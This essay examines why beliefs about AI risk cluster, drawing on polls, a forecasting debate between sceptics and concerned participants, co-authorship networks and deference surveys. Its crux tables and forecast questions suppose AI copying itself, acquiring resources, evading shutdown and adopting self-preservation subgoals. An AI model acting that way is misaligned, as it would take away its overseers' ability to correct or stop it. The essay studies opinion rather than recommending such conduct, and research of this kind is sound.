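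Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* interviewed tens of thousands of Claude users around the world and found that hope and alarm about AI tended to coexist within each person rather than divide people into camps. These users had chosen to use AI, but Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports a similar mixture in an October 2026 poll of over 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to increase economic growth but not jobs.

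Headline results like these give the share of people who hold each view, which is not enough to show whether the beliefs that go together among experts also go together among the public. A pollster could find out by asking people with no connection to AI research about the nine statements. With about 1,450 people in each of two groups, a survey could reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.25 in one from 0.15 in the other. The pollster should also ask respondents how much they have read or heard about AI risk, to check whether the beliefs go together among those who have had little contact with the camps.

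### Party differences

Political parties could lead people to hold certain beliefs about AI together even if the arguments for those beliefs were unconnected. So far, Democrats and Republicans differ only modestly on regulation. More than 70 per cent of the people in Anthropic's poll of Americans wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Only 15 per cent of all respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used.

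An 11-point gap is close to what Macy and colleagues found in their worlds without social influence, and well below what they found in the worlds with it. Americans may not yet have learned which position on AI regulation belongs to their party. But the figures come from one question in one poll, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing, and people could disagree more sharply about particular laws than about regulation in general.

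Party gaps of this size could not produce a noticeable bundle of beliefs. If Democrats and Republicans differed by 11 points on each of two AI questions and nothing else connected the answers, the two beliefs would correlate at only about 0.01 or 0.02, far below the 0.25 that Field required to count two beliefs as connected.

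## Structured debates between people worried and unworried about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk to see whether they would change their estimates after hearing the other side's reasons at length. Surveys cannot show this. The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, which gave AI experts and superforecasters an incentive to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

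Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for worrying about AI, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an "adversarial collaboration," in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025.

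### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to put the probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI.

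Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants then argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned outside experts on AI risk in three one-hour sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

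| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate explains little of this change. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they had become less worried because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one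 changed an estimate to correct a typing error.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. But some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

Small shifts in belief are also common when scholars collaborate with their opponents on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Fifteen of the 22 people in the AI project deliberately changed their estimates, so they were fairly open to revision if any change counts, but most of the changes were tiny compared with the distance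 between the camps.

### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each participant's probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, assuming that the participant's probabilities were consistent.

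They then calculated each crux's "value of information", the amount of uncertainty about catastrophe that a person should expect the answer to remove. If U is catastrophe and C is the crux, the calculation amounts to

value = h(P(U)) − [P(C) × h(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × h(P(U if not C))]

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The function h measures uncertainty. It is zero when someone is sure either way and largest at a probability of one half. Dividing the value by h(P(U)) gives a percentage, and a crux would score 100 per cent if it revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

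In one of the researchers' examples, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 per cent. The person's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 per cent if AI gained that ability by then and fall to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2 per cent of the person's uncertainty, which would put the question among the concerned group's best cruxes. The median reduction from each participant's single best crux was 5.3 per cent for the concerned group and 9.5 per cent for the sceptics.

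A consistent sceptic cannot expect their estimate to move much more than this. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance that their estimate will ever reach 1 per cent, because otherwise it should already be higher. Sceptics who reason coherently should therefore expect only small changes, and this does not show that they are closed to evidence.

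A second measure is how much a crux would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, this crux would close 5.35 per cent of the gap, or about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

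Even that figure depends on the forecaster. Yael puts the chance of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent, which would rise to 30.5 if the tests found these abilities and fall to 19.4 if they did not. Blake's estimate would stay close to 0.2 per cent either way. Yael sees a 31.5 per cent chance that the tests will find the abilities, which implies no expected change in the gap. Blake sees a 15 per cent chance, which implies that the gap would shrink by about 1.8 points on average. The published figure combines the two forecasts. So the camps would converge mainly if the tests find nothing, as Blake expects, because Yael would then become less worried.

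### Beliefs that divide the camps without driving them

The forecasts on individual questions show which beliefs went together in this group, and the value-of-information results show which of those beliefs participants said would affect their estimates of catastrophe.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Sceptics' median probability | Concerned median probability | Value to sceptics | Value to concerned |
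|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.29% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Tests find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI adopting convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation | 14% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
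| The US government requires testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in one year (by 2070) | 2% | 43% | 0.02% | 8.93% |

The camps barely differed on technical progress, and the sceptics were slightly more optimistic about AI in mathematics. They differed sharply on whether AI would seek to preserve itself and gain resources. This pattern resembles the clusters Field found among AI researchers. The sample cannot show how strongly these beliefs correlate in general, because the Institute picked people from opposite ends of the debate.

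The fourth and fifth rows are the most useful for choosing between the explanations. The camps were 51 and 70 points apart on these questions, yet the median person in each camp said that learning the answer would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In Converse's terms, this is static constraint (either belief predicts someone's camp) without dynamic constraint (changing one belief would change the other).

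There are coherent explanations for it. One concerned participant thought that such subgoals would be easy to demonstrate, so a published study would add little information. A testing law could lower the risk directly but also be a sign that something alarming had prompted it, and the two effects might cancel out. Participants also spent no more than ten minutes on most of these questions. Another question was about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37 per cent in the ten-minute version and 17 per cent after about an hour's thought, which changed the event from a reason for more worry to a reason for less.

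The two camps' forecasts of explosive economic growth did not overlap, so everyone who thought such growth fairly likely also thought catastrophe fairly likely. But participants disagreed about how growth would affect their estimates of catastrophe. Ten said it would raise them, eight said it would lower them and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain dangerously powerful AI, others that people must have learned to control it. A common cause fits this pattern better than a direct inference from growth to catastrophe, because someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful within decades has reason to expect both.

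### The longer term and the burden of proof

The two camps' views were closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent probability that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. The groups disagreed about timing, with the concerned group giving 35 per cent for the period before 2100 and 1 per cent for the years after 2200, while the sceptics gave 7.6 per cent for before 2100 and 20 per cent for after 2200.

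Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 per cent and the concerned at 88. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected the last few tasks to be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, and physical abilities to lag behind mental ones. They also thought companies or governments might develop powerful AI and decide not to use it widely.

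Much of the remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would vanish within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent, given that many large mammals had died out after humans reached their continents.

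Each side therefore multiplied different probabilities. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for everyone to die, while a concerned participant lists the things that must go right for people to survive. If each list has five items, each with an even chance given the ones before, the probability of extinction is about 3 per cent from the sceptic's list and about 97 per cent from the concerned participant's. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it gives no reason to start from one list rather than the other.

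The sceptics also gave less weight than the concerned group to long, untested theoretical arguments, an attitude that one of Bensinger's readers saw in sceptical machine-learning researchers. The cases for self-preservation drives, explosive growth and catastrophe all rely on such arguments, so distrust of them could link several of the sceptics' beliefs. It would also explain why 80 hours of reading and discussion changed their views so little, since a debate supplies mostly arguments and they were waiting for demonstrations. They still took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

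### Two explanations for the stalemate

Both the social influence and internal coherence explanations predict that eight weeks of discussion with the other camp will change people's views little. Under social influence, neither side will give much credit to what the other says. Coherent reasoners who start from different assumptions should also keep disagreeing, like Freeborn's simulated agents, especially when the discussion produces few new facts.

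Some details of the project do bear on trust. Of the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's would not change. If the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Concerned participants would learn much less from that than from the alignment researchers' change of view.

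We would expect this pattern if people trust those who resemble them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence than trying to conform. Someone who finds the other camp's reasoning poor now also has a reason to discount its future conclusions. But participants did not give the same weight to experts in general. If at least 40 per cent of a hypothetical panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers agreed that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue self-preservation and resources, the median person in each camp would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

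Participants did not always predict correctly what would change their estimates. Concerned forecasters mostly expected particular AI policies to have little effect, yet three of them lowered their estimates within two months because political attention had shifted, one from 60 to 30 per cent. They may have been responding to the general political mood rather than to any one policy, but inferring people's reasons from their stated forecasts can still miss something important.

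Recruitment adds another difficulty, because each camp shared social ties as well as assumptions. The concerned participants came largely through one network of funders and researchers, so they may have shared colleagues and reading as well as conclusions. Most of the sceptics belonged to the small community of superforecasters. The project had no participants who held one camp's views but belonged to the other's network.

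Several further measurements could separate the explanations:

- Researchers could present the same result under different names, as they would to measure mistrust in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. Coherent reasoning about the content predicts similar changes whoever the source is, while influence through trust predicts larger changes when the source is an ally.
- They could ask both camps to forecast catastrophe under the same detailed scenario. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of this type, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of faster AI progress under several hypothetical conditions. If the gap in risk estimates vanished once everyone assumed the same facts, different premises would explain it. If it survived, the camps must also reason differently from the same premises.
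- When the 2030 questions resolve, the Institute could compare each person's change with the change they had predicted and with the average change among their peers. People who reason coherently should follow their own predictions, and people who depend on their group should follow the group even when the cruxes point the other way.

The third test would need estimates from shortly before and after each resolution, taken before participants had talked to one another. Otherwise participants might all change their estimates together because they had read the same news.

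### Whether the worried are worried about everything

If general pessimism were the common cause of the AI beliefs, people who rate AI risk high should also rate unrelated risks high. There is some support for this in the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every extinction risk, including nuclear war and biological threats. But the gap was much larger for AI, where the median expert's estimate of extinction was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Pessimism might explain the part of the gap that all the risks share, but the rest must be due to something specific to AI.

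The shared part has other possible explanations. Specialists may have chosen to study a danger because it already worried them, which would lead them to rate that risk high without being gloomy about the others. People also differ in how readily they use very small numbers. In one of the tournament's tests, the typical member of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a 5 per cent chance when answering in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million when answering in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, which could lower all their estimates.

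The 2023 forecasts are similarly mixed. The concerned group thought a declared war between major powers nearly six times as likely as the sceptics did, though some may have had AI in mind as a cause. But the sceptics thought it more likely that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100 (4 per cent, against the concerned group's 2 per cent). If the sceptics were simply optimistic, they would not have given the higher forecast for misuse or put so much risk in later centuries.

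A better test would compare individuals within one group. If the AI experts who gave a high probability of extinction from AI also gave a high probability of nuclear extinction, a general outlook or a habit of using large numbers would be a plausible cause of both. Differences between group medians cannot show whether the same experts gave both high estimates.

### Whether timelines and risk go together

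Someone who expects powerful AI soon has more reason to worry about a catastrophe this century, since there is less time to prepare. But the Institute's forecasts suggest that people can expect similar timelines and still disagree about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small difference compared with their disagreement about extinction.

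By 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on some questions, reversing the earlier order. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

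These dates assume that the milestone will happen, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The median superforecaster gave the broad milestone an 80 per cent chance of ever happening, and the experts' figure was similar. A forecaster who gives it that chance reaches an overall probability of 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts reached 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so their unconditional forecast would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

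These dates and the 2023 risk estimates came from different groups of people, so they are not directly comparable. The collaboration's concerned participants were chosen because they were worried about AI, whereas the 2026 experts came from a standing panel that the Institute launched in June 2025 to follow forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters are a more stable category. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. But the 2023 sceptics were a handful selected for their low estimates of extinction risk, and AI advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026.

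The collaboration allows a fairer comparison because the same 22 people gave both dates and risks. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold, even though they agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. But their dates for AI displacing humans as the dominant force were 405 years apart. So whether timelines belong to the bundle may depend on which milestone a survey asks about. To find out, the Institute could ask its current panel for dates on both kinds of milestone and an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, then correlate the answers across individuals.

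## Who works with, learns from and defers to whom in AI risk research

The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates held different views and came from different social networks. If AI researchers in general work mostly with people from their own camp, they have more chances to pick up its beliefs. Co-authorship records are the largest body of evidence on whether they do.

### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

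For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

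Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, as pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

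Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels raised the figure to 21.5 per cent.

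The 83.1 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Roytburg and Miller say it describes authors who focus exclusively on one field. But a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written one of these papers together, because the paper's terms would count towards both authors' records and make at least one of them mixed. All collaborations between pure authors would therefore be within one community.

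Roytburg and Miller probably assigned authors who worked in both fields to whichever one they leaned towards. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. If there are only two groups, 100 collaborations within safety imply 36 between the groups and 77 within ethics, so 177 of 213 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, are within a group.

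Writing a paper together also makes two authors look alike, whatever their interests. Suppose everyone writes three papers, with the topics decided by coin toss and the co-authors chosen at random. Two people who wrote a safety paper together each lean towards safety if at least one of their other two papers is about safety, which has a probability of 3/4. They lean the same way 62.5 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it separates authors from the papers that determined their labels. A fairer test would classify each author in a pair using only the papers they did not write together.

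The large share of mixed authors also makes the divide look less sharp, but it does not prove that the fields have merged. A single word can be enough to class an author as mixed, and the safety list includes words as common as "testing" and "validation". Authors also specialise to some extent. Among those with two or more papers, 51 per cent were mixed, compared with at least 59 per cent if they had picked their papers at random from the collection.

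The comparison with shuffled labels probably exaggerates how hard it is to get from one community to the other. Shuffling gives some of the safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more co-authors because they have written more papers. Comparing pairs of authors from different communities with pairs from the same community avoids this problem.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
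|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author was more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. The connection rate between the two communities was 2.4 percentage points below the average of the rates within them. At seven steps, the gap was one point and no longer statistically significant.

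Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the communities. The 1 per cent of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would appear in any network where a few people have very many co-authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1 per cent's share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

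The network is based on topics, so it provides little information about beliefs. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail on unusual pictures counts as a safety author, whatever they think about extinction. Much of the debate also takes place outside conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, and noted that the newest safety research often appears in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. Accelerationists are even harder to find in such data because many are investors or executives who don't publish research.

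The two fields have become more similar in what they write about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found that the similarity rose over the years, mostly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. Ethics researchers have also started to study jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The fields may be learning from each other or both responding to the spread of chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise a third possibility, that researchers in both fields now use AI tools that make their prose more alike.

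### Why a network cannot separate influence from selection

Even a perfect record of friendships and beliefs would not show whether friends had influenced one another. Shalizi and Thomas point out that people may choose friends who share their hidden traits, and that those traits also shape opinions. A friend's past opinion would then help predict your future one even if the two of you never discussed the subject.

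Suppose half the students at a university have a taste for speculative arguments, which no survey measures. In any year, 80 per cent of these students worry about AI, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The students do not influence one another, but in 90 per cent of friendships both students have the taste or both lack it. A student then has a 64 per cent chance of being worried this year if their friend was worried last year, and a 36 per cent chance if the friend was not.

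The same two percentages would appear if friendships were random and 29 per cent of students copied their friend's opinion from the year before, while the rest decided by coin toss. Following the same students over time does not solve the problem either. In the first version, among students who were not worried last year, 45 per cent of those with a worried friend are worried this year, compared with 25 per cent of those with an unworried friend. An analyst could easily conclude from this that worry spreads from friend to friend.

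Some researchers have tried to detect influence by looking at one-sided friendships. If one person names another as a friend but is not named back, the one who did the naming should be influenced more. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people who had no influence on each other, and ran the simulation 5,000 times. In about 77 per cent of runs, the estimates still differed in the direction expected if influence were present. So if junior AI researchers came to resemble the senior researchers they cite more than the reverse, that would not prove that the juniors had copied the seniors.

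Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of attributing copied choices to a shared trait. In another of their simulations, people started with random choices and copied their neighbours, who tended to share a trait unrelated to the choice. The trait soon predicted the choice, and in one run the association later reversed. If engineers are more sceptical about AI risk than philosophers, the cause may be their training, as an earlier section suggested, or they may have copied the scepticism of the engineers they happen to know.

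Friends and colleagues also live through the same events. Employees of an AI company, for example, may all become more worried in the same month because they have seen the same unreleased model. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and treats it as separate from homophily. Removing the effect of homophily would require very detailed data about why people form ties, and existing network datasets seldom include it.

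Shalizi and Thomas show that influence can be measured if researchers observe either the traits that shape people's opinions or the traits that shape their friendships. In AI research, those might include people's training, what they have read and how far they trust theoretical arguments. Nobody can be sure such a list is complete, so an experiment would be better. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among equally qualified ones by lottery, then survey the admitted and rejected applicants a year later.

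That comparison would combine the effects of new arguments and new colleagues. To separate them, the fellowship could randomly assign fellows to discussion groups and give every group the same reading list. If each group developed its own view on whether AIs could be moral patients, the reading could not explain the differences between groups.

### How people enter each community

The AI safety field actively recruits people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a hypothetical computer science student who is looking for like-minded people, joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the forums. The paper identifies four activities through which the community grows and develops its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting,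 research, and prize competitions.

The student's story involves both selection and influence. The student was already interested in the ethics of AI and wanted to meet people who shared that interest, but the group then chose much of the reading. Because *Superintelligence* contains arguments as well as conclusions, the student might also have connected the beliefs by reasoning about them. The paper shows that the community has many opportunities to influence newcomers, but not how much newcomers' beliefs change.

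Much of this activity takes place outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's burdens but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. If newcomers hear mostly from people inside that ecosystem, a weak initial connection between two beliefs could become a strong one, as in the latte simulation.

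AI safety is growing fast, which gives researchers a good chance to study people as they join the field. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, after growing by 21 to 30 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles roughly every three years, so at least half of its members are fairly new. The paper also reports that 37 per cent of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, work full-time in the field.

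The BlueDot figure shows that courses and careers are connected, but not what participants believed when they enrolled. Many may have signed up because they were already worried about AI risk and wanted to work on it. People at the Harvard talk on AI risk were also worried before the talk began.

Course organizers could learn much more by asking students to rate Field's nine statements before the first session, after the last one and a year later. They would also need to record which arguments the course taught, to identify any beliefs that students adopted without hearing a case for them in class.

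Funders could also align beliefs by paying only people who agree with them. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes a field that relied on a single donor until government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. But grants do not fully determine what researchers study. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Companies also pay their own staff to do this work, so grants measure only part of the financial pressure on researchers.

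The ethics community relies more on academic conferences. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018 and supplied about a fifth of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection. But ethics authors were less closely connected to one another than safety authors were. If people picked up their beliefs mainly from co-authors, opinions should vary more among ethics researchers than among safety researchers.

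Timnit Gebru describes a view that predates the present divide. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Émile Torres, Gebru recalls first hearing about effective altruism more than ten years earlier. Gebru disliked the plan to use data to find the most efficient way to give money from the start, because it seemed abstract and removed from the people nearby. This suggests that the view came from temperament or prior values rather than from copying others. But it is one person's memory, and the students Holyoak and Simon studied remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their later ones than they had been.

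### Whom people defer to

People defer when they adopt another person's judgement without checking the reasons for it. Sam Clarke thought this was common in forecasts of advanced AI. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asked people who lacked the time to form their own view to say whose view they were repeating, instead of just giving a date such as 2040. Clarke also invited readers to take a survey about whom they deferred to.

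In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

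The organisers also grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions. A reader who consulted all three might think they had three separate reasons to expect AI by a certain date, when the estimates had much the same basis. Some of the people named may also have been deferring to one another.

The number who named themselves is probably too high. People on these forums admire independent thinking, so respondents had a reason to claim it, perhaps even to themselves. The line between deferring and thinking independently is also unclear. One comment, which also appears in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, argues that technical reasons often work as disguised testimony. A listener may believe the reasons changed their mind when they were trusting the speaker. Clarke replied that this was a good point and admitted having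 done it many times.

Another reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. When the reader asked why, they answered that many smart people they trusted had said so. On a podcast, they might have given technical reasons instead, and an analysis like Koçak and colleagues' would have recorded a coherent argument.

Deference on timelines creates a bundle of beliefs only if people also follow the same source on other questions. Someone who relied on Kokotajlo for all of Carlsmith's premises would end up with consistently high estimates, while someone who took timelines from Kokotajlo and a view of the off switch from LeCun would hold a mixed set. Clarke's survey asked only about timelines, and only on forums popular with people worried about AI risk. A better survey would ask safety researchers, ethics researchers and accelerationists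 whom they trust on each question.

It could also ask everyone for two estimates, one that ignores other people's opinions as far as possible and one that takes them into account. A forecaster in *Broad timelines* already makes this distinction and usually gives probabilities closer to the independent view "to avoid deference cascades", in which people repeat estimates that others then repeat. The forecaster adds that the two are hard to separate because even the independent view came from talking to many people.

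If the AI risk beliefs correlated much more strongly in the second set of estimates than in the first, deference would be helping to bundle them. Equal correlations would be harder to interpret, because people could have worked out the connections themselves or absorbed them from others so long ago that they now seemed like their own.

### The claim of a shared ideology

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres propose a historical explanation for what people in AI believe. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven related ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

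| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself until it far surpasses humans |
| Cosmism | Humanity's descendants should settle and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better |
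| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important in ethics |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the evidence that Gebru and Torres drew from the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres trace this family of ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenicists who helped to develop transhumanism. They also point to overlapping membership, a shared expectation of either paradise or doom, and repeated instances of prejudice, including support for Charles Murray, whom they describe as a scientific racist. By their account, billionaires sympathetic to the ideologies have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

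Nick Bostrom is their standard example of how the ideologies overlap. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres describes Bostrom as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped to found longtermism. Torres adds that Bostrom is a close colleague of Ben Goertzel, a leading Cosmist, and has close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. These last three connections are social ties rather than beliefs.

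Examples like Bostrom cannot establish that the ideologies go together in general. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 30 per cent chance of accepting each of the seven ideologies, and accepting one does not change the chance of accepting another. About 290 of them would still accept at least five. A historian who wrote only about those 290 would describe a tight bundle where there was none. Testing the claim requires also counting the people who accept only one or two.

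In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the claim. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen believes that delay causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the way Republicans and Democrats both take elections and free speech for granted. An outsider could miss such assumptions because the people who share them rarely state them.

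Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Brennan also describes how people accept a chain of strange conclusions up to some point and then stop, often without being able to say why. This variation suggests that neither logic nor group pressure leads people to accept the full set of ideas.

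According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres similarly concede that some people who want to build AGI do not hold these views, but maintain that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. That could be true if the believers control the money. The claim would then be about who sets the direction of AI development, and would leave open how ordinary researchers' beliefs go together.

### What shared ancestry can explain

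Gebru and Torres trace both sides of the AI risk debate to the same intellectual ancestors, so ancestry cannot explain why people end up on opposite sides. Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" have the same vision of a digital, space-faring future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres as calling the effective altruists' and the accelerationists' visions "more or less identical". A common history may explain why both groups expect AI to be so powerful, but something else must explain why only one of them expects the off switch to fail.

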